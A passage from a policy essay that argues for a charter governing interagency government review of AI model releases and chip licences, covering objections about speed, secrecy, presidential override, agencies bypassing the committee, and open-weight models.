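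If the charter treated silence as consent, as export licensing does, Homeland Security, which was understaffed and missed the filing deadline, would have counted as a third vote for the whole order. The sale would have passed three to two on 24 May. Defense could still have appealed, but it would have had to persuade the deputies to overturn an approval.

### Objections to the charter

The charter can mostly meet the likely objection from some developers that 30 days is too slow when a competitor can launch next week. A case without an appeal ends by day 19, updates can take five days, and developers can submit a model while still preparing its launch. The committee can also act on an urgent danger within a day. The timetable may be too fast, since every case that runs from the committee's vote to the President includes two weekends.

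Getting the charter into force would take much longer. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Congress could likewise enact the charter's temporary orders first. In the meantime, the President could put into force the provisions without a statute mark, including the evidence file and the written dissents.

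The charter is also much less secretive than the present review, whose framework the White House declined to publish. The rules would be public, and the committee would publish its vote and unclassified reasons within a month of each decision. The exact thresholds, the attack instructions and the intelligence would stay secret. A developer that lost because of classified evidence would have to trust a judge to read it in private, and a company refused a chip licence would not have even that judicial review.

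A President could still override the committee fairly easily, and the charter can only partly prevent this. The President decides the final appeal, which is defensible for questions of policy, and can dismiss the secretaries whose departments vote. The charter's main protection is that it requires the President's instruction to be in the file, where a later Congress can find it.

An agency could also bypass the committee. If Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was right that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic needed no interagency review, a commerce secretary could restrict another model the same way while the committee was still starting its review. The President could forbid this by executive order, but could also change the order the same day. If Congress enacted provision 5, such a letter would be illegal and the developer could ask a court to cancel it. This is probably the most important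 statutory provision, because without it the government could avoid all the others.

The charter gives the committee no good way to deal with models whose weights are already public. The committee can stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but it can't recall copies or make a Chinese developer submit a model. It could test a Chinese open model on the day of its release and have CISA warn the hospitals and utilities most at risk. Its decisions about chips might also delay the next Chinese model, though probably not for long.

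Open models also weaken the case for restricting hosted ones. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at finding software flaws, blocking the release of a hosted American model prevents little harm and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The testers should therefore compare every submitted model with the best open one. If the two are about equally dangerous, the committee should normally allow the release.
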